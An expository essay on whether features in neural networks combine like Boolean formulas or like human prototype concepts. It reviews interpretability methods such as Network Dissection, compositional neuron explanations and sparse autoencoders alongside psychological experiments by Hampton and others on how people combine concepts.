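# Whether neural features compose like logical concepts or like human prototypes

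## What would it mean for neural features to combine logically or like prototypes?

Interpretability researchers study what the internal parts of a trained neural network respond to and what they do. They typically find a part that responds to something recognisable, such as water or dogs, and label it with a word. When one word fits badly, they often join several with AND, OR and NOT, as in formal logic. Psychologists have found that people combine everyday concepts differently. People judge by resemblance to a typical case, let a good fit on one concept make up for a poor fit on the other, and credit combinations with properties that neither concept has alone. The predictions that researchers can draw from a label built from several concepts therefore depend on whether the network follows formal logic or the human pattern, and it may follow neither.

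Suppose an image classifier has one unit labelled "water" and another labelled "blue", and both respond strongly to a photograph. The photograph may show blue water, but it could also show a brown river under a blue sky. Blue water is a safer conclusion if both units respond to the same patch of the picture, but it still rests on an assumption about how later parts of the network combine the two responses.

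That assumption affects what a unit's label implies. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, gave unit 483 of ResNet-18, a scene-recognition network, the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The label fits two readings. If the unit combines features logically, it stays inactive on blue water, however obvious the water is. If it instead adds up evidence for water and subtracts something for blueness, a very clear view of a blue lake could still activate it.

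### Neurons, features and labels

A neuron, or unit, is a single component of a network that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. In an image network, it outputs one number for each position in the picture, so its activations show where in the picture it responds. To compare these activations with concepts such as water, Mu and Andreas converted them to yes-or-no values. They counted a unit as "on" wherever its activation was above a threshold that only 0.5% of that unit's activations exceed. They also treated each concept as a yes-or-no function, so water has the value 1 wherever human annotators had marked water and 0 elsewhere.

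The usual score for a match is intersection over union (IoU), the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. If a unit is on at 100 pixels, the word "water" applies to 150, and 50 pixels are in both sets, the union has 200 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the convention that a unit represents a concept if the IoU passes a set value. A concept label therefore indicates partial overlap, which may be small.

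Single neurons are often a poor place to look, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts and one concept can be spread over many neurons. Many researchers therefore speak of features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the underlying idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as an equation:

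f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a text x. Each a is a direction that stands for a concept, and each z measures how much the text involves that concept. For example, one z might measure how much the text is about cats. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

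A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of the few learned directions whose numbers are above zero. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "latent" for a direction the autoencoder has learned and "feature" for a concept the model really operates on. This distinction matters because a latent may not match a feature.

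Language models commonly label latents by examining the text around the places where each latent is active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses four latents that are active on the word "growing", and for one of them a short human label misses a subtlety in the machine-written label. Two interpreters can describe the same latent differently without any change in the network.

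### Membership and typicality

A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the set of properties people use to tell what belongs. The psychologist Hampton illustrates the difference in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* with "triangle" (a closed figure with three angles) and "trilateral" (a closed figure with three sides). The two words apply to exactly the same figures but define them by different properties.

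Theories of concepts disagree about what form an intension takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the classical theory, on which an intension is a definition. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. On prototype theory, an intension is a prototype, a summary of properties that count to different degrees. A thing falls under the concept if it has enough of these properties, and no single one need be essential.

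Typicality is how good an example of a category something is. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are fully birds, so typicality and membership must be different quantities. Hampton derives both from similarity to the prototype. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 up to a certain point, then climbs and levels off at 1 well before similarity reaches its maximum.

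Thresholding a neuron similarly turns its graded activation into on or off, which removes every difference above the threshold. Whether those differences track typicality has to be tested. A stronger response to one lake than to another might mean that the first lake is a better example of water, or only that its picture is sharper.

### Boolean rules and their graded version

In Boolean logic, "A AND B" is true when both parts are true, "A OR B" when at least one is, and "NOT A" when A is false. If each concept is treated as the set of things it applies to, AND takes the overlap of two sets, OR combines them, and NOT takes everything outside a set. Labels of this kind are still in use. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives "((Cat OR Car) AND White)" as an example.

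Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on sets with degrees of membership, extends the rules to values between 0 and 1. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, AND is the minimum of the two values, OR is the maximum, and NOT is one minus the value. If a patch of greenish lake is water to degree 0.9, river to degree 0.2 and blue to degree 0.3, then it is "water AND blue" to degree 0.3, "water OR blue" to degree 0.9, and "NOT blue" to degree 0.7. The formula for unit 483 has the value 0.7 for this patch, the smaller of 0.9 (for "water OR river") and 0.7 (for "NOT blue").

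The minimum is only one choice for AND. Multiplying the values gives 0.27 for "water AND blue", and the Łukasiewicz rule, which adds the values and subtracts one, gives 0.2. All three rules are t-norms, and no t-norm can give more than the minimum, 0.3. In every t-norm, combining a value with full truth leaves it unchanged, and lowering one of the values never raises the result. So "x AND y" can be at most "x AND 1", which is x, and by the same argument it can be at most y.

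An average, by contrast, can exceed the value of the weaker part. The average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, so if 0.5 marks the border of membership, the patch counts as blue water although it does not count as blue. Psychologists call this overextension, and Hampton's participants showed it in several experiments. It is a useful test because it is evidence against every t-norm.

### Three patterns of combination

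The table compares Boolean combination with two alternatives. In additive combination, the result is a weighted sum of the parts' contributions. In interactive combination, one part's contribution depends on the other part.

| | Boolean | Additive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in "A that is B" | Requires membership in both; the degree never exceeds the weaker part | Requires a large enough total; strength on A can make up for weakness on B | Depends on fit to the new combination, which can exceed the fit to either part |
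| Order of the parts | Makes no difference | Makes no difference with equal weights; can matter if the main noun weighs more | Can matter, since one concept may override the other |
| Negation | Every A falls under "A that is B" or "A that is not B", never both | B counts against the item; a very strong A can still pass both tests | Denying B can change which attributes of A remain |
| Inheritance of attributes | All defining attributes of both parts carry over, and nothing is added | All attributes carry over with adjusted weights, and nothing is added | Some attributes disappear and new ones emerge |

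The standard example of interaction is the pet fish. A guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish but a poor example of either a pet or a fish. A typical pet is warm and cuddly, and a typical fish lives in open water and ends up as food, but none of this is true of a typical pet fish. People also think of pet fish as brightly coloured, which isn't part of the prototype of pets or of fish.

Adding features together is compositional but not Boolean. Compositionality requires that the meaning of a complex expression depend only on the meanings of its parts and the way they are put together. A weighted sum meets that requirement. Parts that interact can meet it too, if a fixed rule determines how they affect each other. A combination violates the requirement when the result draws on knowledge that neither part contains, such as the fact that pet fish live in tanks. Evidence that features do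 not combine like logical formulas is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they fail to compose.

A simple composite prototype is very close to the additive pattern. Suppose an item's similarity to a prototype is a weighted sum of its scores on each attribute, where the weights are the attributes' importance for the concept. If we build a prototype for "blue water" by averaging each attribute's importance for "blue" and for "water", an item's similarity to the combination is exactly the average of its similarities to the two parts, and a threshold on that average decides membership. Hampton's model also starts from averaged importances, but it becomes interactive in its later steps, which drop weak or conflicting attributes and add new ones.

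The threshold also makes additive and Boolean combination hard to tell apart. Suppose a unit adds a value for water to a value for blue and switches on when the total passes 1.2. If each value is either 0 or 1, the unit is on only when both are 1, which is a perfect AND. But if water is 0.9 and blue is 0.4, the total is 1.3, and the unit switches on for something that is hardly blue. An experimenter who tested only clear cases would conclude that the unit follows logic, because only borderline cases show that a high value for one feature can compensate for a low value for the other.

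Plain addition also has a weakness. Peng and colleagues would expect to recover several properties from the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", including tennis, each of the two players, an event in England and a decisive victory. All of these would also hold if Nadal had won, so a sum of features can distinguish the two outcomes only if another feature records who did what.

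### Three questions about combination

Discussions of whether features "compose" often conflate questions that need separate evidence. One question is how best to describe the response of a single unit. Mu and Andreas address it by searching for the logical formula for which the inputs that satisfy it best overlap the inputs that activate the unit. Their result describes what activates the unit but leaves open how the unit affects the rest of the network.

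It is natural to expect the representation of "yellow shovel" to keep the latents of "shovel" and add those of "yellow". As Bolik and colleagues write, "A shovel should not become less of a shovel because it is yellow." Boolean and additive combination both predict this, since neither removes anything, so finding the latents intact would not decide between the two. Losing them would count against both, at least if the latents accurately reflect the features. A combination might also have its own direction. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree standing alone would then take a second invented word, "nosidewalk", and they argue that needing such extra words pushes an efficient vocabulary back towards separate words for the parts.

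Features can also combine in their effect on the model's output. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ask whether the effect of several latents together equals the sum of their separate effects. A sparse autoencoder's decoder guarantees that the latents' directions add up at that layer. The remaining layers can still make one contribution strengthen or cancel another. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects must add up if the rest of the computation is a weighted sum plus a constant over the cases tested, but real networks are not built entirely this way.

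Even a single latent's effect on the output can differ from what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored latents in the Gemma 2 language models on both. The input score measures how closely the words that most activate a latent match the words its direction favours, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model produce those favoured words. One latent that responded to the word "primary" scored 0.82 on input and almost zero on output. Amplifying it very strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, which favoured "hair", scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output, and amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored high on both, so a label based on activating examples can accurately describe what triggers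 a latent and still be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

Effects may also vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, contrast a latent tied to a fixed piece of information, such as Paris, with one that supports an operation, such as copying an earlier word. Removing the copying latent affects whichever word the prompt calls for, so it may have no single effect to add to the effects of other latents.

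The three questions can have different answers within one network. Suppose a layer represents "blue water" as exactly the direction for blue plus the direction for water, so the phrase is additive. The unit with the threshold of 1.2 reads that layer, and each direction contributes either 1 or 0, so the unit's response is a Boolean AND. The output is 1 when the unit is on and 0 otherwise. When both blue and water are present, removing either one or both lowers the output by 1. Adding the separate effects would predict a drop of 2 for removing both, so the joint effect is interactive. Yet the best-fitting additive rule accounts for two thirds of the variation in the output over the four possible combinations of blue and water.

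## How do people combine concepts, and where do they depart from logic?

Much of the research on how people combine concepts goes back to the pet fish puzzle, which the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith published in 1981. Suppose people rate a guppy 0.4 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. The minimum rule, which gives the highest scores of the fuzzy rules for AND, gives the guppy only 0.4 as a pet fish.

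No formula can compute the typicality of a combination from the typicality of its parts alone. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, recall a figure that Osherson and Smith described in 1982, halfway between a circle and a square. It is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better round square than a round circle. Such a formula would start from the same pair of numbers in both cases, so it would give the same answer. The typicality of a combination must also depend on the contents of the two concepts.

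Neither example shows that people break the rules of logic. A penguin is a typical flightless bird but an atypical bird, which is consistent because it is still fully a bird. Gert Storms and colleagues tested many combinations and found some items that were more typical of the combination than of either part, but according to Hampton (2014), in *Conceptual combination*, the guppy was not one of them. Logic constrains membership rather than typicality, so the serious test is whether people include things in a combination that they exclude from one of its parts.

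### Sports that are games

Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes an experiment in which 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later (earlier accounts give one week), they judged which of the activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports".

Someone who combines "games" and "sports" with a logical AND will accept exactly the activities they accepted in both categories. Hampton's participants also accepted 25% of the activities they had called games but not sports, and 54% of those they had called sports but not games. The opposite inconsistency, leaving out an activity they had placed in both categories, was much rarer, at 11%. To test whether people were just trying to say yes about as often as no, Hampton added items that raised the expected share of yes answers from a quarter to a half.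 This did not change the answers to the other items.

Some of the inconsistency could still be noise, because people forget their answers and change their minds about borderline cases. Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, proved that a logical but forgetful person would on average err equally often in both directions. To measure the noise, they had a control group judge the single categories twice, a week apart, and then joined the second set of answers with AND themselves.

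| What participants did in the second session | Accepted the combination after rejecting a part | Rejected the combination after accepting both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rated membership and typicality on one scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Answered yes or no | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Chose among four answers, such as "just a vehicle" | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Judged single categories again (control) | 5.4% | 4.2% |

The percentages are shares of all responses. The control group's errors nearly balance, while the groups that judged combinations erred mostly towards inclusion. Students changing their minds still explains many of the overextensions, since the control group produced almost half as many as the yes-or-no group. Hampton's 54% is therefore probably an overestimate of the effect. Each row covers only eight students, so the best evidence for the effect is that the imbalance appeared in all three versions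 of the task.

People became more lenient as the number of categories grew. In a further experiment, Chater and colleagues used sets of three categories, such as weapon, tool and farm equipment, with 12 students in each group. They counted 34 overextensions when the researchers did all the combining with AND, 53 when students combined two of the categories, and 117 when students combined all three. They compare this to a director casting a play who wants a tall, blond actor with a Scottish accent but will settle for average height and sandy hair if the accent is right.

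### Separate groups, negation and word order

Someone who has just judged whether chess is a sport may treat chess differently when it comes up again. Hampton (1997), in *Conceptual Combination*, avoided this by having six separate groups of 20 Stanford students judge the same items under different headings. For one pair of categories, the headings were "buildings", "dwellings", "buildings which are dwellings", "dwellings which are buildings", "buildings which are not dwellings" and "dwellings which are not buildings".

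If 60% of people think that something is a building, then logically no more than 60% should think that it is a building which is a dwelling, however the two beliefs are related. The students' acceptance rate exceeded this limit for 29% of the items in positive combinations and 69% in negated ones. In positive combinations, the rate usually fell between the rates for the two parts and never exceeded both by more than 2.5 percentage points. An average of the two rates would behave similarly.

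The results for negation were odder. In one group, 80% of students called a tree house a building, while in another group every student called it a dwelling which is not a building. Logically, at most about 20% should have. In groups of 20, chance will push some items slightly over this kind of limit, but it is very unlikely to produce so large a gap. For 12% of the items, a majority of one group accepted "A which is B" and a majority of another accepted "A which is not B". The overlap was larger for items near the border of B.

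Word order also mattered, although it makes no difference to logical AND. In every combination without negation, a concept had more influence when it stood in the relative clause than when it came first, so "tools which are weapons" and "weapons which are tools" cover slightly different things. Some concepts also outweighed their partners in both positions, which Hampton calls dominance. Hampton and Jönsson mention two possible reasons, that the dominant concept is the smaller category or that it is the more coherent one. With negation, dominance still appeared on average, but concepts no longer had more influence in the relative clause.

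People's judgments departed from logic but still followed a regular pattern. An equation with a weight for each part and a term for their product accounted for about 93% of the variation in average ratings. The round square shows that no formula of this type can be exact, but an approximate one works well for ordinary pairs of nouns.

People also depart from logic when they combine concepts with OR. Hampton (2017) reports that no participant called a mushroom a fruit and only half called it a vegetable, but 90% accepted it as "a fruit or a vegetable". People can also make the opposite error. They were more willing to call an ashtray a household furnishing than to call it "either a household furnishing or furniture".

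### The composite prototype

Hampton proposes that overextension occurs because people merge the attributes of two concepts before judging what belongs to the combination. For example, concepts A and B might each have three typical attributes, with none in common, and a thing might belong to either concept if it has at least two of that concept's three. The combination then has six attributes, and the same two-thirds standard requires four. A thing with two attributes of each concept belongs to A, B and the combination. A thing with all three attributes of A and one of B also has four, so it counts as an A that is a B even though it is not a B.

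Compared with AND, the pooled rule errs only by admitting too much. Six attributes that a thing either has or lacks allow 64 different profiles. AND admits 16 of these, because there are four ways to have at least two of A's three attributes and four ways to have at least two of B's. The pooled rule admits the same 16 and six more, each with all three attributes of one concept and one of the other. It admits nothing that is neither an A nor a B, since such a thing has at most two of the six attributes. People's judgments of positive combinations were close to this pattern.

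Pooling cannot explain why a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet, however, because a pooled score is only an average. Suppose a typical pet lives in the home, is cherished by its owner and is cuddly, while a typical fish has fins, breathes in water and ends up on a plate. The guppy has two of the three attributes on each list and four of the six on the pooled list, so it scores no higher as a pet fish than as a pet. Hampton adds a step in which people remove attributes that clash. Fish cannot be cuddly, and people do not eat animals they cherish, so they remove "cuddly" and "ends up on a plate". The guppy has all four remaining attributes.

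Hampton looked for such changes in a 1987 study. One set of participants listed attributes for single concepts such as "pet" and "bird" and for their combinations. A second set rated how important each attribute was, on a scale from necessary to impossible. An attribute's importance for the two single concepts predicted its importance for the combination. The correlation was about 0.8, close to the ratings' reliability of 0.85, so most attributes carry over in a regular way.

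The combined concept "pet bird" lost the attributes "cuddly" and "fly south in winter", and gained "live in cages" and "talk". Participants mostly kept to two constraints that logic would also impose: an attribute that was necessary for one part stayed necessary for the combination, and an attribute that was impossible for one part stayed impossible. The one exception to the second constraint was talking, which participants judged impossible for birds but not for pet birds.

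New attributes can come from memory, as when people recall the caged birds they have seen in pet shops, or from reasoning. In *Concepts and Prototypes*, Hampton (2000) describes people who had to imagine a piece of fruit that is also a piece of furniture. They imagined huge pineapples carved into chairs, then worried that the fruit would rot and proposed disposable furniture or genetic modification.

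### Adjectives and selective modification

Pooling treats both concepts alike, which suits "pets that are birds" better than "red apple". In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) treat the noun as a frame that the adjective changes. Their prototype for "apple" has dimensions such as colour, shape and texture. Each possible value of a dimension has a number of votes that reflects how common and noticeable that value is. Each dimension also has a weight, called diagnosticity, for how well it distinguishes apples from other things.

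In their illustration, colour has a weight of 1, with 25 votes for red and 5 for green. Shape has a weight of 0.5, with 15 votes for round and 5 for cylindrical. Texture has a weight of 0.25, with 25 votes for smooth and 5 for rough. A particular red apple has 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth. To find its typicality, take the votes it shares with the prototype on each dimension, subtract the votes that only one of them has, multiply by the weight and add up the results:

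1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 21.25

The adjective "red" changes the prototype in two ways. It moves all 30 colour votes to red, and it raises the weight of colour, which doubles in the illustration. "Brown" does the same for brown. The same arithmetic then gives these scores for two apples that differ only in colour:

| | "apple" | "red apple" | "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
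| A red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| A brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

The scores reproduce three patterns that Smith and Osherson found in people's ratings. A red apple is more typical of "red apple" than of "apple". This increase in typicality is larger when the adjective names an unusual colour (120 points for the brown apple against 45 for the red one). A brown apple is even less typical of "red apple" than of "apple".

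The model leaves every other dimension unchanged, but people adjust some of them too. Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, gives the example of a neon-green carrot, which most of us would take to be inedible or even poisonous, although neon-green sweets are edible. Smith and colleagues also limited their model to typicality. A good shape and texture can partly make up for the wrong colour in the total typicality score, but they held that something must be both red and an apple to be a red apple.

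Hampton argues that a large enough weight on colour can keep everything that isn't brown out of "brown apple", which the philosopher Jerry Fodor had denied. If colour weighs more than all the other features together and the threshold is at least as high as colour's weight, nothing can pass on the other features alone. A threshold slightly above colour's weight also keeps out brown shoes, which match only on colour. A weighted sum can therefore make one feature a strict requirement if its weight is large enough.

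### Do concepts compose if prototypes do not?

Fodor and Ernest Lepore used the pet fish to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes. People understand endless new combinations, and anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Lepore explain both facts by compositionality. They argue that prototypes are not compositional, because how well something fits the prototype of pet fish does not depend systematically on how well it fits the prototypes of pet and fish. Many complex concepts, such as "not a cat" or "pink if it's square", also seem to have no prototype.

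Hampton and Jönsson concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional but deny that they need to be. They argue that the content of a combination depends on general knowledge as well as on its parts and their arrangement. People can understand endless new combinations as long as they can apply the same rules again to the results, and pooling allows that. They can judge "not a cat" by dissimilarity to the ordinary cat prototype, which makes a theorem a better example of a non-cat than a dog. Hampton and Jönsson admit that the appeal to knowledge could become an excuse for any result, but answer that the theory still makes testable predictions, such as compensation between borderline concepts.

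Jesse Prinz takes a middle position. As Del Pinal describes it, people use what they know about a combination when they know something relevant, and otherwise rely on the parts alone. Del Pinal wants to keep strict compositionality. He holds that a word gives access to a rich store of attributes, and that context selects some of them before the concepts are combined. The combination uses only those attributes, and people draw inferences from their other beliefs afterwards. For example, participants in an experiment by Johnson and Keil gave arctic bicycles spiked tyres, but they had several minutes to think and could have inferred the tyres from other beliefs.

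Connolly, Fodor and two colleagues asked people to rate how likely various sentences were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 10. Plain sentences, such as "Ducks have webbed feet", scored 8.3 on average. The average fell to 7.7 for sentences with a typical modifier ("Quacking ducks have webbed feet"), to 7.0 for those with an untypical one ("Baby ducks have webbed feet") and to 6.5 for those with a second modifier added ("Peruvian baby ducks have webbed feet"). If a combined concept inherited every attribute of the noun that the adjective does not affect, the scores should have stayed level. Del Pinal proposes that people carry the attribute over from the noun, then allow for the chance that an unusual kind of duck is unusual in other ways. Jönsson and Hampton found that attributes rated more likely for the plain noun also tended to be rated more likely for the modified one, which suggests that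 people do carry attributes over, but with less confidence.

Timing might show whether people add outside knowledge while they combine concepts or afterwards, but there is little evidence so far. McElree, Murphy and Ochoa had people verify statements about phrases such as "water pistol" under time pressure. Facts true only of the combination ("Water pistols are harmless") became available about 84 milliseconds later than facts also true of the noun ("Water pistols have triggers"). Del Pinal takes this short delay as a sign that people retrieve remembered facts along with the meaning of the phrase. On his account, people add attributes they have to work out, such as spiked tyres, after combination, but the studies he reviews had not timed those attributes. Both sides accept that the concept people end up using contains knowledge from outside its parts.

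### Is membership logical even if typicality is not?

Other critics accept prototypes as an account of typicality but think that category membership follows logic. Hampton's *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (2007) discusses two versions of this view, one by Osherson and Smith and one by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee. Kamp and Partee start from a fault in fuzzy logic. If someone is tall to degree 0.5, the minimum rule makes "tall and not tall" true to degree 0.5, although it seems plainly false.

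Kamp and Partee's remedy is to consider every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line between tall and not tall. Nobody is on both sides of any such line, so "tall and not tall" is always false. The degree to which someone is tall is the proportion of these lines that put them on the tall side. If the line could fall anywhere between 170 and 180 centimetres, a man of 172 centimetres is tall to degree 0.2. This measure cannot capture the fact that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, because both are birds wherever the line between birds and other things is drawn. Kamp and Partee conclude that typicality needs a separate account.

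Hampton replies that two measures can behave differently and still depend on the same scale. For example, the highest notes on a piano all count equally as high notes, yet some are higher than others, and pitch determines both facts. He also asks how borderline cases would be ranked when a concept has no single scale like height. Tomatoes are better candidates for fruit than pumpkins, and he sees no plausible basis for that ranking except similarity to typical fruit, which Kamp and Partee hoped to do without.

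The yes-or-no data are direct evidence against the idea that people's membership judgments follow logic. If only typicality judgments departed from logic, overextension, dominance and the effect of word order should have shrunk or vanished when Hampton looked at acceptance rates instead of typicality ratings. All three effects remained, in much the same pattern.

A defender of logic can reply that concepts change when people combine them. "Building" may have a narrower sense in "dwellings which are not buildings" than it has alone. If so, the students who accepted tree houses applied AND correctly, but to a narrower category. Chater and colleagues describe each concept in a combination as a context for the other, and Hampton grants that people use concepts in broad and narrow senses. We cannot tell from acceptance rates whether people combine shifted concepts logically or fixed concepts illogically.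 But under this defence the logical rule loses most of its usefulness, because if the borders can shift in every phrase, we can no longer use what people call a building to predict what they will accept as a dwelling which is not a building.

The membership data do not bear on Fodor and Lepore's objection either. Averaging two prototypes produces overextension and is still compositional. The objection concerns attributes, such as living in cages, that come from outside the parts. Hampton and Jönsson concede the facts about these attributes and dispute only whether they matter. The data also do not explain why it sounds wrong to say that chess is a sport which is also a game, but not a sport. Hampton and Jönsson suggest that people can combine the same prototypes in two ways, either by merging them into one or by keeping them apart and requiring a thing to satisfy each.

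### Quantum models

Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo model the same judgments with the mathematics of quantum theory. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer; they borrow the rules of quantum probability, in which a concept is a vector and context can change its state. In the simplest case the model adds the vectors for two concepts, at right angles to each other, and rescales the sum to length one. (Physicists call this a superposition, a different use of the word from the one for neural networks.) If people accept an item under the two concepts with probabilities p and q, they accept it under the combination with probability

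(p + q)/2 + c

The extra term c can be positive or negative, depending on how the two vectors line up with respect to the item. If 90% of people call chess a game and 40% call it a sport, the average is 65%, so the model predicts 65% plus c for "a game and a sport". Under ordinary probability, that figure could not exceed 40%.

That flexibility is also a weakness, because a close fit is little evidence for the model if researchers choose c for each item after seeing the data. In his comment on the model, Hampton objects that it treats typicality and membership as one quantity, and that it fits precise mathematics to averages from only ten participants per item. He sees no conflict between the model and the composite prototype, which explains the same effects less precisely, but he would like the model's parameters tied to measurable attributes.

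### Rules that people do learn

People can also learn purely logical categories. Psychologists in the 1960s studied why some concepts are so much harder to learn than others but never found the answer, and Feldman returned to the question in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). Participants saw drawings of "amoebas" that differed in yes-or-no features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and learned to tell the members of a species from the rest (Chater, *The logic of human learning*, 2000). The difficulty of a species depended on its Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest formula that picks out its members.

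Suppose that amoebas are large or small, dark or pale, and round or irregular, which makes eight kinds. Each of the following rules admits four of them:

- "large", which mentions one feature
- "(large AND dark) OR (small AND pale)", which mentions four
- at least two of large, dark and round, or "(large AND dark) OR (round AND (large OR dark))", which mentions five

The last rule is the two-out-of-three standard from Hampton's example, which a prototype can represent well. No prototype that adds up separate features can represent the middle rule, that size and shade must match. A large dark amoeba and a small pale one would both have to reach the threshold. But a large pale one and a small dark one have the same features between them, and so the same combined score, so at least one of these mismatched amoebas would reach it too. By Feldman's measure, however, the matching rule should be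 slightly easier to learn than the two-out-of-three rule.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) place Feldman's study and a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins at the peak of a research programme that ranked concepts by the complexity of their formulas. This research has had limited influence. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* notes that most current theories rely on stored examples and give simplicity a surprisingly small role. Chater asked how far Feldman's result extends beyond Boolean concepts.

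The amoeba results are compatible with Hampton's because the two come from different conditions. The amoebas had clear-cut features, so no participant had to decide whether one was large enough to make up for being rather pale. Hampton's participants constantly had to make that kind of decision, because the categories "sports" and "games" both have unclear boundaries.

People's grasp of logic is also easy to disrupt. Most people will agree that "a flug which is also a loki" is a flug, even without knowing what either word means. Yet in an experiment by Jönsson and Hampton, many people agreed that all sofas have backrests but disagreed that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do. People made this mistake less often when they saw the two sentences side by side, but some still made it.

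### The human benchmark

People therefore follow logic for some combinations and depart from it in different ways for others. When both concepts have sharp definitions, pooling their attributes gives the same answer as AND. Hampton and Jönsson use the example of a bachelor doctor, who has to meet every condition for being a bachelor and every condition for being a doctor. The answer also matches AND when only one concept is vague, since a bald bachelor still has to be a bachelor. When both concepts are vague and the item is near the border of at least one, people let a good match to one concept make up for a poor match to the other. They add and drop attributes when they know, or can work out, something about the combination as a whole.

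A neural network that departs from Boolean logic may still not combine concepts as people do. Compensation and an overlap between "A that is B" and "A that is not B" are both weak evidence that it does, because a weighted sum with a threshold can produce them. Changes in attributes are a stricter test. To combine "pet" and "bird" as people do, a network would have to keep most of the attributes it represents for each, lose those that clash, and gain others, such as living in cages, that it represents for neither one alone.

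## How are neurons described with Boolean formulas?

To test whether neurons combine concepts as logic does or as people do, researchers need descriptions of neurons precise enough to be proven false. Boolean formulas are the most exact descriptions in use. They developed from a method that described each neuron with a single word.

### One word per neuron

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to label every unit of an image network automatically and to score how well each label fits. This required pictures with the location of each concept already marked, so they merged several existing collections into one dataset, Broden. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures and the rest to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on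 a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Stretch the unit's map of activations, which is much coarser than the picture, to the picture's size.
3. Mark each pixel as on or off by the 0.5% threshold that Mu and Andreas later adopted.
4. Compare this mask with the mask of every concept, adding up overlaps and unions over the whole dataset, and label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU.

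Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If the unit and the concept cover equal areas, only about 8% of each has to overlap to pass this low threshold. But low scores are partly due to the method. A unit is on at only 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers 5% of all pixels cannot score much above 0.1, even if every active pixel falls on it.

IoU lowers a label's score if the label is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imagined "pet" neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. Scoring a label by the share of active pictures it applies to would rate "animal" as highly as "pet", and scoring it by the share of its own pictures that activate the neuron would rate "dog" as highly as "pet". IoU gives "pet"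 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. The researchers also tested 18 measures by deleting half of a correct concept's labels at random, or by adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. IoU was one of only five that passed. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

Bau and colleagues also checked their labels against human judgment. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the pictures. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden's colour and texture words suited few of the units there, and 82% of the human ones. Both comparisons cover only units that people could describe consistently.

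Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units at all. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, which replaced each unit with a weighted sum of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted for it would classify pictures exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network, at least, the original units matched human concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

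### From words to formulas

The single word that best matches a neuron can still describe it poorly. Network Dissection labels unit 106 of ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When Mu and Andreas allowed a formula of ten concepts, they got one that included eight sports venues, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, and excluded football fields and railings. The IoU rose to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label available.

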